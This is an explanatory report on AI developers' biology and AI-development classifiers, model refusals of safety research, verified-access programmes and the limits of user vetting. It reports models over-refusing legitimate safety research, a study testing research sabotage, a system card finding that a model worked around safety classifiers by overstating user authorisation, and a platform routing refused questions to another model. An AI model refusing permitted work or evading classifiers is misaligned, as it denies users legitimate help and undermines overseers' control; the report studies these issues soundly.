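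Such problems are easier to find when the fallback to another model is visible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming work, Anthropic measured 84.3% for Fable 5 and 88% for Mythos 5. It reported that 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7% by itself. The blocks therefore probably lowered Fable's score.

Researchers still have to check which model wrote each answer in their records. According to Anthropic's developer guide, when the weaker model keeps answering after a fallback, its later answers lack the usual fallback marker but include the name of the model that wrote them. A researcher who looks only for the marker could attribute Opus's answers to Fable. A single answer can also combine text from both models if the block comes partway through.

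### The restriction as of late 2026

The restriction on frontier development still exists. Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 says it covers "a narrow set" of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design and writing kernels (low-level programs that run calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. Pretraining pipelines are no longer among the examples, but Anthropic may still restrict them, because it presents neither list as complete.

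Anthropic says these blocks have some of the lowest false-positive rates, but acknowledges in its developer guide that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger them. It has not published a rate for the visible version, or said what share of the blocked requests comes from universities and safety organisations.

Even a very accurate classifier would have trouble separating safety research from frontier development, because the two often use the same methods. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes the border between them as extremely blurry. For example, a researcher might train a large model to deceive people in order to test ways of detecting deception. That requires the same training software as a commercial model of the same size, so a block on writing it could well be intended. But a block on a question about a small model trained on one computer would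 be a false positive.

Anthropic's terms are broader than the classifier's stated target. They prohibit using Claude to develop competing products and services, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence" models, as a commenter on the same essay quoted them. Another commenter joked that nobody should tell Anthropic they had used Claude to adapt an openly available model. The classifier is not meant to stop most such work, so a researcher can't infer from a block, or the lack of one, whether the terms allow a project.

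### How often models refuse safety research

The published measurements of refusals on AI safety tasks mostly concern the models' own decisions, not classifier blocks.

The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage research they had been asked to help with. An AI grader flagged a small number of cases as sabotage, but human reviewers found that all of them were false positives. Refusals were a bigger problem, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 often declined to help with the research at all. Across five groups of scenarios, refusals depended mainly on the purpose of the research, and the models refused safety-related research more often than general research.

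This result is awkward for a company that wants its models to support safety research. Safety projects may sound more suspicious than ordinary programming because their descriptions mention deception, sabotage or removing safeguards. If so, a researcher who explains a project's purpose could get less help than one who leaves it out.

Later results from Anthropic are better. For the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic sent models single requests for programming help with a clear AI safety application. Mythos 5 refused less often than any earlier model the company had tested, and Fable 5 refused only slightly more often than Mythos 5. However, the test didn't cover long sessions, which are common in real projects. The results also probably come from the original Fable 5, because Anthropic doesn't list this section of the system card among those it changed when it replaced the hidden safeguard. The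 test wouldn't have counted an answer secretly weakened by that safeguard as a refusal.

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rates how much a refusal would harm safety research. It rates the harm as high for two kinds of experiment. One measures how pressure affects reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The other studies emotional instability, which could make a model behave erratically. Only Kimi refused or redirected these experiments, and it did so less than 1% of the time.

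Refusals were much more common in a group of experiments about distress in AI models. When the user said that the experiment was not for research, Claude Opus's refusal rate rose from 15–17% to 51%, and Kimi's from 13–18% to 55%. The GPT, Gemini and Grok models refused this version 4–10% of the time. The study rates these refusals as doing little harm to safety, because the user had given no research purpose or had denied having one.

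The two outside studies seem to conflict. In the UK study, a safety purpose made Claude refuse more often, while in the distress experiments, denying a research purpose increased refusals. The models and tasks were different, so both results could be right. In both cases, the stated purpose affected the model's answer, as did the technical work. Changing the description might therefore change the model's answer, but it's less likely to help with a classifier triggered by hazardous text in the files.

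A tester could measure classifier blocks by sending the same safety tasks to Fable and Mythos and recording the category of each block. The two share an underlying model, so most of the difference in results would come from Fable's extra safeguards.

### Exemptions for safety researchers

Most known exemption programmes are for a subject such as biology or cybersecurity. A safety researcher can benefit only if their work fits one of them.

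| Route | Who can use it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted individuals and organisations | Relaxes the biology safeguards |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Vetted defenders and security testers | Relaxes the cyber safeguards |
| Anthropic's external testing | Evaluators chosen by Anthropic | Can provide versions without harmlessness training |
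| OpenAI's Daybreak | Vetted defenders and security testers | Reduces refusals on cyber work |
| OpenAI's life-science access programme | Selected institutions | Allows more detailed answers on dual-use biology |

Anthropic's September 2026 system card names the first two as the programmes that relax Mythos 5.1's safeguards, and doesn't mention one for AI development. On its help page for Fable, Anthropic says it is considering more access for cyberdefence and biology research, but doesn't mention AI research.

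The two programmes could help with hazardous material. A company that builds tests of hacking ability might qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but individuals can't apply for that tier. It is unclear whether Anthropic would approve writing harmful prompts or grading harmful answers as a use.

Anthropic gives some external evaluators much deeper access, letting them test versions of a model with and without harmlessness training. Researchers at the nonprofit METR tested the model's ability to do AI research. Removing harmlessness training affects the model's own refusals but doesn't necessarily switch off the classifiers. Anthropic chooses these evaluators, so this access is of little help to a university group with its own research question.

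Free or discounted use lowers a researcher's costs but doesn't relax the classifiers unless the company separately agrees to relax them. There is the least public evidence on whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google makes such agreements with safety researchers outside formal testing. It is also unclear whether Google will relax Gemini's own safeguards for a safety researcher's work on hazardous material.

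Lambert proposed a more direct solution in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. He thought Anthropic should have created a programme giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the AI development safeguards, and that it could decide who qualifies by checking customers' identities. This could work well for a university group with a few chips, which is easy to tell apart from a major AI company. It would be harder to apply to researchers like Lambert who help build open models, because competitors can use whatever they publish.

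## Options for a life scientist whose queries are blocked

Life scientists have more options than AI safety researchers because Anthropic and OpenAI both run access programmes for biology. But these programmes have demanding requirements, and applying to one is the wrong response to a simple classifier mistake. It makes sense for a scientist to find out first what blocked the request.

### Finding out what happened

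A disappointing answer may come from a classifier block, a fallback or the model's own refusal. On Claude, they look like this:

| What happened | In Anthropic's apps | Through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier block, fallback on | A notice of the switch and a label naming the weaker model | An answer that carries the weaker model's name |
| Classifier block, fallback off | The conversation pauses | A response marked "refusal", usually with a category such as "bio" |
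| Model refusal | The chosen model declines, with no notice of a switch | A response marked "refusal", or an ordinary answer in which the model declines |

Refusals are easier to misread through the programming interface, which a laboratory's own software uses to send requests. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from a consultancy for life-science companies, explains that a refusal arrives with the code HTTP 200, which normally means that a web request succeeded. Software that looks only for error codes will miss it. If a program asks Fable to list the genes mentioned in each of 500 abstracts, and 20 requests return refusals with no text, the program may record that those 20 abstracts mention no genes. The programmer can prevent this by having the program check whether the "stop_reason" field contains "refusal" before it uses the answer.

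Developers also have to turn on fallback by setting the "fallbacks" parameter to "default". The interface then retries a declined request on the model Anthropic recommends. Okonkwo and colleagues probably hadn't turned it on in July 2026, when none of their refused medical questions got an answer from a weaker model.

If the refusal is written in ordinary prose, it probably came from the model itself rather than a classifier, so an access programme that relaxes the classifiers may not help.

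A query may also be blocked because of text the scientist didn't type. Benchling, which makes laboratory record software, has connected its platform to Claude so that scientists can ask about their own data, including notebook entries. A question about last month's cell cultures could bring in a page about growing a virus, which the classifiers would also check. The scientist should note which files and connected services Claude was using. A laboratory that uses Claude inside another company's product may need to ask that company for the block's category and whether fallback is on.

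On OpenAI's GPT-5.6, an answer that stops partway through may be a block, although an ordinary technical fault can look much the same.

### Reporting a mistake

The next step is to judge whether the developer's rules allow the request. Take three questions that Fable might send to a weaker model:

- A hospital technician asks why a damaged blood sample gives a false potassium reading. This is routine medicine, so the block is almost certainly a mistake.
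- A teacher asks how a snake toxin stops nerves from signalling. Toxicology is a restricted subject on Fable, but Anthropic rewrote its rules in August 2026 to allow teaching. The block is probably a mistake.
- A virologist asks why a respiratory virus won't grow in a new cell line. Anthropic restricts professional research of this kind on Fable, so the block is probably intended.

The technician and the teacher should report the error. Developers can send reports to Anthropic's API support team, as Anthropic advised for Sonnet 4.5. A useful report includes the time, the model, the category, any attached files, and a sentence or two on why the request is ordinary medicine or teaching. It should leave out patient details and unpublished results that the company doesn't need.

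Reporting a false positive may improve a later version of the classifier, but it is unlikely to unblock a virologist's current work. Virologists can also complain to the company, which might change its rules if enough of them do. In the meantime, a virologist needs a different model or verified access.

### Keeping a record

Scientists who intend to publish need to know which model produced each result. IntuitionLabs recommends recording the exact model identifier and time of every request, along with any fallback to another model. Each response from Anthropic's interface includes a usage record listing the attempts made before the answer arrived.

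The date matters because a developer can replace a classifier without renaming the model. Fable 5 kept its name when its biology classifier changed in August. If a methods section gives only "Claude Fable 5", readers can't tell whether Fable or an Opus model answered the biology questions.

The same borderline request might pass in the morning and fall back to another model in the afternoon, because Anthropic's classifiers check the answer as well as the question, and a language model's wording varies from one attempt to the next.

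Researchers used to reduce this variation by lowering the "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Claude models from version 4.7 onward return an error if the user changes it. Lowering the temperature never removed all the variation. IntuitionLabs describes a 2026 preprint that reports 480 runs of a data analysis with six models. Even at a temperature of zero, some of the estimates led to different conclusions about the same question.

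A good log therefore makes a result traceable but not exactly repeatable. For any finding that matters, the scientist should run the analysis several times and report how much the answers differ. It also helps to do this soon, because other laboratories can repeat the work on the same model version only until Anthropic withdraws it, on a retirement date announced in advance.

### Choosing a substitute model

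The fallback model is the simplest substitute and is good enough for many questions, but it can perform much worse than the original model on harder work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests models on scientific research tasks carried out on a computer, Anthropic measured scores of 52.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.0% for Opus 5, its fallback model for biology. The standard error was about four percentage points for each model.

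A scientist can also choose a different model from the start. The table adds results that Anthropic published on the same test in November.

| Model | Terminal-Bench-Science score |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 75.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | 74.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 64.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 58.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.6% |
| Opus 5 | 29.0% |

Opus 5.5 scored about twice as high as Opus 5, so it is worth trying directly for a project that Fable keeps blocking. It may also block the work, as it did in Constantinides and Quick's saponin test. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon scored even higher, but they have their own safeguards.

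The scores aren't broken down by field, so they are only a rough guide for biologists. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards, scored within a percentage point of each other, so the safeguards evidently had little effect on the average score. The safeguards could still make a model useless for a virologist.

Open-weight models give a laboratory more control. It can run its own copy on its own computers with fixed settings, and no company can change the classifier halfway through a study. Some open-weight models also scored higher than Opus 5 on the saponin question. But the laboratory has to provide the computing power and check the quality of the answers. It also remains responsible for following its institution's biosafety rules, since no developer is monitoring the work.

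Anthropic subsidises scientists' use of its permitted models. Its *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, announced 10,000 places on a one-year plan. Standard places are free, and places with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month. The applicant must be a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a research group, or hold an equivalent post at an academic or nonprofit institution, and can then add the rest of the laboratory. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project.

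This funding does not unblock a researcher's queries. When Anthropic announced the plan, it wrote that biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to its Opus models "for now". The credit programme screens proposals for biosecurity risks, but Anthropic says that even successful applicants get no access to non-public models.

### Blocks in automated work

A program that works through hundreds of steps overnight needs instructions in advance for handling a block, because nobody is there to see the notice and decide what to do. The three sensible choices are to stop at the block, continue on a weaker model, or skip the item and carry on.

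Suppose a laboratory starts a run of 60 connected steps at 8 p.m., and a classifier blocks step 20. If the program stops, the scientist arrives in the morning to find a third of the work done. If it switches to Opus, the weaker model, and stays there, the run finishes, but Opus has done 41 of the 60 steps, and any mistake it makes at step 20 can affect the later ones. Skipping a blocked item is safe only if the items are independent, such as a stack of unrelated papers.

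Continuing on a weaker model can create a false scientific result. Suppose a laboratory asks Fable to read 1,000 papers on medicines and record which ones report liver damage. The 200 toxicology papers among them all fall back to Opus, the weaker model. Half of the papers in each group report liver damage, but Fable finds 90% of those reports and Opus finds 80%. If neither model records damage that a paper didn't report, the laboratory's results will show liver damage in 40% of the toxicology papers and 45% of the others, even though the true rates are equal.

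| | Papers | Papers reporting liver damage | Reports found | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers, read by Fable | 800 | 400 | 360 | 45% |
| Toxicology papers, read by Opus | 200 | 100 | 80 | 40% |

The laboratory might conclude that toxicology papers report liver damage less often, although the difference comes entirely from the change of model. If Opus read all 1,000 papers, it would find fewer reports, but the apparent rate would be 40% in both groups. The laboratory could also have Opus reread 100 of the papers that Fable handled, to estimate the difference between the models and correct for it.

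For measurements like this, using one permitted model throughout is usually better than using the strongest model with gaps. For exploratory work, such as drafting code or searching for ideas, fallback is more convenient and the mixture of models matters less. IntuitionLabs considers a pause the safer default for research teams that want to know when a block has happened. That is good advice when someone is at the screen. For an overnight run, the program should also save its results after every step, so that a block may delay the run by hours but doesn't erase completed work.

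Programmers should also instruct an automated agent to stop or use the approved substitute when it is blocked, and to record what happened. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring had caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An agent that tries to get past a mistaken block can make an honest laboratory look as if it is trying to evade the safeguards.

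The August update may seem to have done little for automated work. According to IntuitionLabs, it cut fallbacks of all kinds by about 67% on Claude.ai, but by only 17% in Claude Code and 7% on the Claude Platform, which companies use to build their own software. These figures include cybersecurity and other fallbacks that the update didn't address. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% everywhere and the others stayed the same, biology's share of the earlier fallbacks was

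67 ÷ 85 = 79% on Claude.ai

7 ÷ 85 = 8% on the Claude Platform

The small overall improvement on the Claude Platform may therefore include a large improvement for the few biologists who use it. A laboratory can find out how much its own access has improved by counting the "bio" refusals in its logs before and after an update.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

If the block is intended and the substitutes aren't good enough, the remaining option is verified access, in which the developer relaxes its classifiers for users it has vetted. Vetted users of Sonnet 4.5 could ask Anthropic's support team for an exemption. Anthropic later worked with the US government to develop a more formal version, the Life Sciences Verification Program, for its Mythos models.

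Participants in the programme use Mythos with biology safeguards designed for professional research and development. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026, and the programme was still an invitation-only trial in early September. Since 17 September it has offered two kinds of grant, Standard Use and High-risk Use. Anthropic limited high-risk work on Mythos until the US government had reviewed it.

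By November, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted life scientists and inviting researchers to apply. Its page for the model has no separate rule for high-risk work, so a virologist should ask whether the limit still applies, and how long access lasts, before building a project around the model.

Organisations can also register through Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* form, which covers both biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic promises only to notify them if they may be eligible. IntuitionLabs noted in September that Anthropic had described the vetting only in general terms, which makes it hard for a laboratory to estimate its chances.

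An approved scientist's queries can still be blocked, because Mythos 5.1 has classifiers for the same categories as Fable 5 and only the biology safeguards are looser for participants. A geneticist who asks Mythos to test the security of a hospital database could trigger a cybersecurity block, so the laboratory's software must still handle refusals.

Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. This can be a problem for a hospital or drug company whose contracts forbid outside storage. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data on infrastructure the customer controls and runs automated monitoring there. Until it is available, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have an agreement that Anthropic won't store their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic doesn't mention the same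 exception for life scientists.

Price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. For each million tokens, Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 for text the model reads and $40 for text it writes, compared with $10 and $50 for Mythos 5.1. A project that reads 20 million tokens and writes one million would cost about $200. As IntuitionLabs pointed out, an organisation has to qualify for access to biology and can't unlock it simply by paying more.

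### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has three routes for life scientists, all of them aimed at organisations.

The oldest, from 2025, is OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which gives selected institutions the more detailed dual-use answers mentioned earlier. Institutions apply through their OpenAI account representative, so a laboratory whose members only have personal subscriptions cannot apply. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weaponisation or other acute risks and continues to monitor for abuse.

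Any organisation can fill in the application form in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, even without a signed agreement. The access covers OpenAI's main models and can be used for work including vaccine and drug development, diagnostics, genomics, public health, laboratory support, biosafety and supervised teaching. An organisation may use the access only for the work described in its approved application, so a group approved for vaccine research should update its application before seeking help with an unrelated toxin project.

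Applicants have to prove their identity and show that the research fits their institution's mission. Whoever submits the form needs authority to sign for the organisation. OpenAI can ask for more documents at any time, and false or outdated information counts as a serious breach of contract.

The terms also cover insider risk, since a qualified scientist with a real post can misuse approved access. The organisation must confirm that it has ways for staff to report misconduct and a named person who oversees the access. It also needs basic insider-risk controls, such as regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for people with special privileges and, where appropriate, background checks.

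The organisation has 24 hours to notify OpenAI of any actual or suspected unauthorised access, any misuse and any violation of the terms. For example, if a visiting student loses an unlocked laptop on a Friday evening and the laboratory suspects that someone has used the account, it can't wait for the university's legal office to open on Monday.

The organisation must also indemnify OpenAI, which means paying certain costs for it. For example, if an employee breaks the terms by lending a login to an outsider, and someone harmed as a result sues OpenAI, the organisation pays the damages and reasonable legal fees. This clause overrides any conflicting term in the main contract, so a limit on liability there may not protect the organisation. The only exception is for government bodies that the law prohibits from accepting such a clause.

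OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business. It can also change the terms by posting a new version, and customers accept the new terms by continuing to use the programme. A laboratory should therefore avoid making a long project depend entirely on this access.

The third route is GPT-Rosalind, where OpenAI directs organisations that need its most capable biology models for advanced research. Access requires a separate request. GPT-Rosalind makes more sense for a group that finds the ordinary models' answers inadequate, while Trusted Access is the more natural first application if the main problem is blocked queries.

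### How the programmes compare

| Programme | Who can apply | Models | Main conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals, after vetting | Mythos | Data kept for 30 days by default; non-biology safeguards stay on; possible limit on high-risk work |
| OpenAI's Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Less restricted versions of OpenAI's services | Review of biosafety and security; weaponisation stays blocked |
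| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | OpenAI's main models | Approved uses only; insider-risk controls; 24-hour notice; indemnity |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations | OpenAI's most capable biology models | Separate request |

Anthropic's programme is more promising for individuals. OpenAI's terms for organisations are demanding, but it has published much more than Anthropic about what it expects, so a university can have its lawyers check in advance whether it can comply.

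It is unclear whether Google offers a comparable exemption from Gemini's biology safeguards. Buying Claude from a cloud company doesn't avoid the blocks. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell Fable 5.1, and Microsoft says its version has safeguards that trigger a fallback for biology requests.

### Two applicants

#### A university virology group

An eight-person lab at a public US university studies how a respiratory virus infects lung cells. When its members ask Fable 5.1 why an infection experiment failed, Opus 5 answers instead, and the app's notice shows that a classifier caused the switch. The question is professional virology, so the classifier is almost certainly meant to block it, and reporting the block as an error is unlikely to help.

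The group can keep working in the meantime. Its leader is a principal investigator at an academic institution, so they qualify for Anthropic's free plan, which includes the Opus models. If the group is comparing many experiments, it should use the same Opus model for all of them.

The leader then applies to Anthropic's programme. Work with a live respiratory virus may well count as High-risk Use, so the leader's first question is whether a grant for High-risk Use currently includes Mythos. Approval for Mythos would be of little use if it didn't cover the group's experiments.

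OpenAI's Trusted Access also fits, because the approved uses include biomedical research and vaccine development. The leader probably can't accept the terms alone, since the person signing must have authority to bind the university. The university needs to name someone to oversee access, arrange a weekend contact and remove the accounts of students who leave. Its lawyers also have to check the indemnity. As a public body, the university might qualify for the exception to the indemnity, but only if the law prohibits it from agreeing to one.

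A group with these arrangements has a realistic case for both programmes. Applying to both makes sense because either company could turn it down or end its access. A similar group outside the US would find it harder to get access from Anthropic. In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the government to add foreign ones. By November it described the users of Mythos 5.2 only as vetted organisations, which leaves it unclear whether a foreign laboratory can join. OpenAI lists no country requirement for Trusted Access applications.

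#### An independent researcher

A computational biologist who left a drug company now works from home, cataloguing toxin genes in public collections of bacterial DNA. Fable sends much of this work to Opus. The researcher has a doctorate and a good publication record but no employer.

OpenAI's programmes are effectively closed to this person. Trusted Access requires an organisation, and registering a company would solve only part of the problem, because a company with one employee can't separate duties between staff or provide an anonymous channel for reporting misconduct. The Special Access Program requires a service agreement and considers the institution's biosafety and security.

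Anthropic is, in principle, more open to researchers without an institution. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said its two access programmes were for vetted "individuals and organizations", so these researchers can apply, although the registration form for Mythos refers only to organisations. They may also have less evidence to offer, because no institution can confirm their identity and the purpose of their work.

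The free plan is also unavailable, because the researcher doesn't lead a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution. The credit programme looks more promising, because Anthropic wrote in August that any researcher could apply. However, its assessment criteria refer to a team attached to a research institution. Credits would pay for Opus but wouldn't relax its classifiers.

An open-weight model is probably the best immediate choice for this project. Cataloguing genes involves many similar, independent tasks, so the researcher can test several models on 50 genes whose functions are already known and use the most accurate one for the rest. A formal affiliation with a university would help more in the long run. The university could include the project in its own application if it agreed to supervise the work and take responsibility for it.

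### Who is left out

Many other people who do legitimate biology outside large institutions face the same problem as the independent researcher. Community laboratories, retired scientists and very small companies may know how to use a model safely but lack the staff to meet OpenAI's conditions. A wealthy university can afford lawyers and someone to monitor access, but a small college with equally trustworthy scientists may decide that access isn't worth the risk of an unlimited bill.

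Fable treats chemistry and biology as one area when it blocks a request, but the access programmes are for the life sciences. A chemist developing a medicine should qualify, but one studying a toxic industrial solvent might be blocked for much the same reason and have no obvious programme to apply to.

Anthropic also opened its own AI-powered biology laboratory in September (Deutscher, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, 2026), so it decides whether potential competitors can use its strongest biology model. If the company published its admission criteria and the number of applicants it rejects, it would be easier to check that it treats those competitors fairly.

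## Whether vetting picks out safe users

Access programmes for biology assume that a person's identity and institution predict whether they will use a model safely. According to an early summary of Anthropic's safeguards, before exempting anyone from the classifiers, staff examined whether the organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected information. These checks are mostly about the employer. They can establish that an applicant works at a real laboratory with secure computers, but they reveal little about how the applicant or the laboratory intends to use the answers.

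Some of the best public evidence on whether vetting picks out safe users comes from people who had no approval. Anthropic's threat intelligence report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons.

### The five cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It described them as working scientists and did not allege that any of them intended harm.

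| Subject | Who was involved | What the classifiers did | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Apparently civilian researchers seeking a grant | Blocked the requests | The work was to take place at a military institute |
| Bird flu | A researcher with a credible institution | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Hidden location and an anonymous email account |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | A reseller's customer, writing a grant application for a state-associated laboratory | Let it through | The reseller's logins shared addresses with banned accounts |
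| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Let most of it through | Access from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude |
| Toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Let most of it through | Requests to keep progress reports vague about the substances |

A classifier block exposed the first case, and the military connection led Anthropic's staff to investigate further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude and could send sensitive questions to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

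In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited because its classifiers had kept the work on older and smaller models, which mainly helped with data analysis, study design and editing. In the smallpox-family case, Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus.

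Anthropic concluded that classifiers can't be the only safeguard, because they can't reliably identify intent in technical work that could be used for good or harm. It also concluded that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities.

The cases support the first conclusion better than the second. Anthropic had not vetted any of these users, so their behaviour can't show how vetted users behave. They seem to have had much of what a vetting team looks for, such as scientific training, an institutional affiliation and public funding. Their location was the main thing that disqualified them. A programme that checked only whether applicants were real scientists at real institutions might have admitted several of them.

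### What outside experts accepted and disputed

Two former US officials who reviewed the findings before publication accepted them. In Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Weber oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw in them real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

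Both went further than Anthropic, whose head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the mosquito-borne virus research into a weapon.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is impossible to tell from the cases what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. The pathogens already cause disease in parts of the world, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself. Military involvement doesn't prove a link to weapons either, since the US military funds research on infections that threaten its own troops.

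The hidden access is also ambiguous. Koblentz said that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but that scientists may just want the best tools for their careers. Another expert told Gounder anonymously that the cases were "compatible with legitimate researchers circumventing geoblocks" to get the help their American and European counterparts already have.

Koblentz seems right about what the evidence can establish. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A connection to such an institution is therefore a weak sign of dangerous work. It may still justify refusing access if the possible harm is large enough, but a company that refuses everyone with that connection will mostly turn away people doing harmless research.

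### Hidden intent, insiders and stolen accounts

Genuine credentials can still mislead. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An interviewer would have found these scientists honest and their projects plausible. Anthropic cites the programme as a precedent for researchers who don't know the purpose of their own work.

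Insider risk is the reverse problem, in which the institution is trustworthy but one of its employees is not. The best-known biological example is the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a senior microbiologist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, acted alone in sending them. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had credentials that would have satisfied almost any vetting team.

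An outsider can also take over an approved account. In separate cases, Anthropic found that criminals had stolen companies' access keys for AI services during break-ins, and that one of them used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key belonged to a legitimate customer, so checking that customer's identity would not have prevented the theft. Phishing-resistant logins and short-lived keys help more, so an access programme's security requirements matter as much as its identity checks.

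In the cases Anthropic chose to publish, none of the biological or cyber misuse involved Fable or Mythos. Chinese AI companies ran large campaigns to copy Claude's abilities, but Anthropic saw no such attempts against Mythos 5, which only approved users could reach. This is weak evidence that vetting keeps some attackers out, because Mythos had far fewer users than the public models, and a careful insider would be harder to detect than a network of thousands of fake accounts.

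### Accountability and monitoring

The best argument for vetting is that it gives the developer each approved user's name, employer and stated project. The developer can then compare the user's requests with that project, without having to know the user's intentions. If a vaccine group suddenly starts asking about toxins, the developer can call the person responsible for the account and ask why.

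A ban also hurts an approved user more than an unapproved one. The operator in the first case lost some accounts and opened new ones, but a university that loses its access can't easily return under another name. Its other researchers lose access too, so they have a reason to watch for misuse.

A hypothetical example shows why vetting and monitoring work best together. Suppose 10,000 honest scientists and five people with harmful intent apply for access. Vetting rejects three of the five, but also 3,000 of the honest applicants. The share of people with harmful intent falls from about one in 2,000 applicants to about one in 3,500 approved users.

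The blocking rule from earlier can also be applied to each applicant. If wrongly refusing an honest scientist costs $1,000 and admitting a harmful one causes $10 million in expected damage, access is worthwhile only when fewer than about one in 10,000 users are harmful, so vetting alone isn't enough. If monitoring prevents three-quarters of the damage, the threshold rises to about one in 2,500.

| | No monitoring (limit: 1 in 10,000) | With monitoring (limit: 1 in 2,500) |
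|---|---|---|
| **Admit everyone** (1 in 2,000 harmful) | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Admit only vetted users** (1 in 3,500 harmful) | Refuse | Allow |

Monitoring requires records, but the platform in the first case used a service that kept no data, which hid what its users were asking. Anthropic therefore considers some data retention necessary for safe access, along with checks on accounts and institutions.

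Developers of specialised biological AI models sometimes leave dangerous data out of training. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues that an AI agent that is good at programming could retrain such a model to recover some of the missing abilities. GovAI therefore expects programmes that verify users' identities to become increasingly important.

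### Lessons from laboratories and DNA suppliers

The United States already vets people who handle dangerous pathogens. Under its select agent rules, a laboratory must register with the government before holding any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins. It must also name a responsible official and accept inspections. The FBI checks everyone who will have access against criminal, immigration and other records.

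CDC staff reviewed 727 reports of possible theft, loss or release from 2004 to 2010 and found 11 laboratory infections and no thefts. The absence of thefts is reassuring, but almost nobody tries to steal a pathogen, so we can't tell how many thefts the checks prevented. Approved laboratories also make serious mistakes. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army facility in Utah had been accidentally sending out live anthrax for years, to nearly 200 laboratories.

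The Ivins case shows a limit of checking people only once. Ivins kept access to anthrax for years after the government tightened the rules in response to the letters. A panel of behavioural experts later reviewed his medical records and concluded that information available at the time should have disqualified him. In 2012 the government added continuing assessments of people who work with the most dangerous agents. An AI company that checks applicants only once would repeat the mistake that laboratories corrected with these assessments.

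Companies that make DNA to order are a closer comparison. Many of them check the customer as well as the requested sequence, much as AI developers vet users and run classifiers on their requests. This screening has been voluntary in the United States for most of its history.

Tests have found large gaps in DNA suppliers' screening. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders with 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge. Thirty-six shipped DNA, and together the pieces were enough to make the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. The test shows that a determined customer could get past most suppliers, but it doesn't measure how many real attackers screening deters.

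Part of the weakness is that suppliers don't routinely compare orders. AI developers have the same problem. In the first of Anthropic's cases, the platform could take a question that Claude would refuse and send it to another company's model. Gounder noted that Anthropic didn't say which model this was or whether it answered. One company's careful vetting can achieve little if the next company doesn't vet carefully, although Anthropic did share its findings with the other developers affected.

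AI access is also harder to control than a vial. An inspector can count the vials in a freezer and notice that one is missing, but when an approved scientist passes a model's answer to a friend, nothing goes missing and the developer's logs show only a normal request. Vetting for AI therefore depends more on the approved person's honesty than the laboratory rules do.

### The cost to honest researchers

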